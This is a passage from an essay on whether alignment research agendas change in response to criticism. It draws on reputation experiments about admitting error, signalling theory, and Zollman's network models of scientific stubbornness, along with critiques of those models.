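Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, did include a baseline. They told 4,786 American adults that a researcher had published an interesting result, and asked them to rate the researcher's ability and ethics. They then described various things that might happen next. The table gives the change in each rating, in standard deviations.

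| What happens next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher reproduces the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher fails to reproduce it and publishes the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher fails to reproduce it and dismisses the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moves on to other questions without checking it | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure raised perceived ability as much as being right did, and raised perceived ethics more. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers but were more forgiving of someone who simply moved on.

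But the researchers did not expect careers to follow these judgments. Ebersole and colleagues also asked them to compare a scientist with boring but certain results and one with exciting but uncertain results. The researchers thought the boring scientist was better and more ethical, but that the exciting one was more likely to get and keep a job. Respect from colleagues is a reward, but someone who needs a salary may care more about the job.

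The general public may be easier to impress. In Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer's *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021), German participants read interviews with invented psychologists. They found a psychologist who promised to adopt reforms more credible than one who refused, but promising to adopt "many" of the reforms rather than "some" made no difference. Meyer and Rowan's organisations need this kind of audience, which rewards a promise without paying much attention to its size.

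Self-criticism itself raised credibility much less. In a second experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues asked participants to rate a psychologist's credibility on a six-point scale. The psychologist scored 4.28 when he expressed doubts about an old finding, 3.63 when he said he had no doubts, and 4.24 when he did not raise the subject. Participants marked him down for overconfidence, but rated self-criticism about the same as silence.

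None of these participants had to judge a team that abandoned years of work, and few if any were alignment researchers. Scientists' behaviour also suggests that they don't see admitting error as an easy way to gain respect. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project's survey, few of the researchers who had stopped believing one of their findings had said so publicly.

### Whether anything changes, and why

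According to Gavin, agendas in alignment turn over quickly, so the claim that directions rarely change is false in this field if taken literally. The sceptic needs to say that criticism rarely causes these changes, so most of the argument depends on the claim that other causes are enough to explain them.

Several cases support the view that these practices are only signalling. Wentworth kept his agenda after a long and careful critique. The Singularity Institute had begun reforming itself before Karnofsky published his objections. ARC changed its plan after Matolcsi left, but progress on the mathematics of sampling could explain the change equally well. Studies of critical letters found no drop in citations to the papers the letters disputed, though citations are a poor measure of research decisions.

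The redesign of AI debate to deal with obfuscated arguments is the clearest exception. This counterexample is enough to show that the practices are not *only* signalling, but nobody knows how common such cases are, because nobody has tracked the outcomes of a representative sample of critiques.

Asking whether another cause was "enough" can also mislead, because criticism may have contributed to that cause. DeepMind changed its plan after its experiments with sparse autoencoders failed, but criticism had probably helped persuade the team to run them.

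A determined sceptic can also fit almost any outcome into the argument. If a team keeps its plan, the sceptic can say that criticism has no effect, and if the team changes its plan, the sceptic can say that something else caused the change. Sceptics should say in advance what evidence would count against the argument, just as alignment researchers should for their agendas. A reasonable test is whether a new plan answers a specific objection and would make little sense without that objection. The debate protocol passes this test, but ARC's new plan probably does not.

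### What a signal can still do

Even if a team published a self-critique purely to impress people, the self-critique could still be useful. In Spence's model, employers hire the right workers even though the degree taught those workers nothing, and a funder could similarly use a demanding commitment to choose between teams. The content of a self-critique also does not depend on the motive for writing it. Barnes and Christiano's method would have defeated human judges just as often if they had cared only about looking honest.

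But a signal can lose its value as people learn to copy it. If unwilling teams notice that funders like self-critiques and begin to publish them as often as willing teams do, a reader's estimate should stay at 30% after seeing one. Funders who reward self-critiques without reading them closely would probably speed this up.

Criticism can also change a field without persuading the people it criticises. An agenda might have 20 researchers, with four leaving and four joining each year. If a critique persuades none of the 20 but puts off half of the would-be newcomers, the agenda will have 14 researchers after three years, and a study of whether its authors changed their minds would find no effect. Kahneman describes research on subtle behavioural cues dying out in a similar way. A funder's doubts can also keep an agenda small, as Open Philanthropy's probably did at MIRI.

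This reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in alignment. Segerie and Ngo both thought that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability, but there is no record of how many then chose something else. A confident but mistaken critique might also put newcomers off a good agenda more easily than it would persuade the researchers who know the agenda best.

### When persistence is right

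In the signalling argument, a team that carries on after criticism is evidence that the criticism did nothing. But a field is sometimes better off if some of its members are slow to change their minds. Kevin Zollman's network models show how this could happen. In the 2010 version, scientists can use either of two methods and do not know which succeeds more often.

1. Each scientist starts with a random estimate of how often each method works.
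2. In every round, they use the method they currently think is better, try it 1,000 times and count the successes.
3. They share the count with their neighbours in a network, and everyone who sees it updates their estimate by Bayes' rule.
4. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether the whole group has settled on the better method.

In his main simulations, one method worked 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Groups in which everyone saw every result settled on the better method less reliably than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two others.

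This happens because scientists learn about a method only by using it. Suppose someone thinks method A works 25% of the time and method B 75%. If the true figures are 80% and 75%, method B will keep performing as expected, and they will never try A and discover their mistake. In a fully connected group, one unlucky batch of results can lead everyone to abandon the better method at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the error. In a ring, some scientists do not hear about the bad batch and keep testing the better method.

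Stubbornness can have the same benefit. Zollman represents a scientist's belief about a method by two numbers, α and β, which act like remembered successes and failures. The scientist's estimate of the method's success rate is α/(α + β). Each new success adds 1 to α, and each new failure adds 1 to β. Someone who starts with 3 and 1 expects the method to work 75% of the time. If they see 8 successes in 12 trials, their estimate falls to 11/16, or about 69%. Someone who starts with 300 and 100 also expects 75%, but the same 12 trials leave their estimate at 308/412, which is still about 75%.

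When Zollman gave his simulated scientists very strong starting beliefs, the fully connected groups became the most reliable, because one batch of misleading results no longer drove everyone away from the better theory. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs to stay diverse for a while and then converge.

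The benefit of sharing less depends on the model's assumptions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran an earlier version of the model with groups of 4 to 100 scientists, different batch sizes, and success rates for the better method between 50.1% and 70%. Sparse networks had a noticeable advantage only when the problem was very hard, with few scientists, small batches of data and almost no difference between the methods. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja changed other assumptions and found that the effect of connectedness depended heavily on context.

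Zollman's historical example, the neglect of the bacterial explanation of ulcers, has also been challenged. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. Zollman blamed the neglect on the wide influence of this study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid".

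Most researchers had lost interest before Palmer published, because earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes and surgeons were having some success with an operation that reduced stomach acid. Radomski and colleagues add that sharing a flawed study widely also makes someone more likely to notice the flaw. They doubt historians will easily find a better example of too much communication leading a field astray.

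The broader idea has more support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of research on teams, argues that many ways of improving a group's solutions, such as slow communication and individual reluctance to change, work by keeping several options open for longer. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) presents a model in which unrestricted information sharing can make a group's beliefs less accurate even though its members cooperate and reason perfectly.

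Alignment may well be one of the hard cases, but more patience will not help a field whose evidence never improves. The scientists in Zollman's model get an accurate count of successes every round, which alignment teams usually do not.

Stubborn scientists are useful in the model because they keep testing their method and sharing the results, including the bad ones. ARC's attempts to explain small trained networks are somewhat like this, since they can fail in public. A team that keeps its agenda but never runs a test it could fail gives other researchers nothing to learn from. Persistence preserves diversity only if most people are working on something else. Interpretability was already crowded in 2023, so one more researcher who refused to leave it would have added very little diversity.
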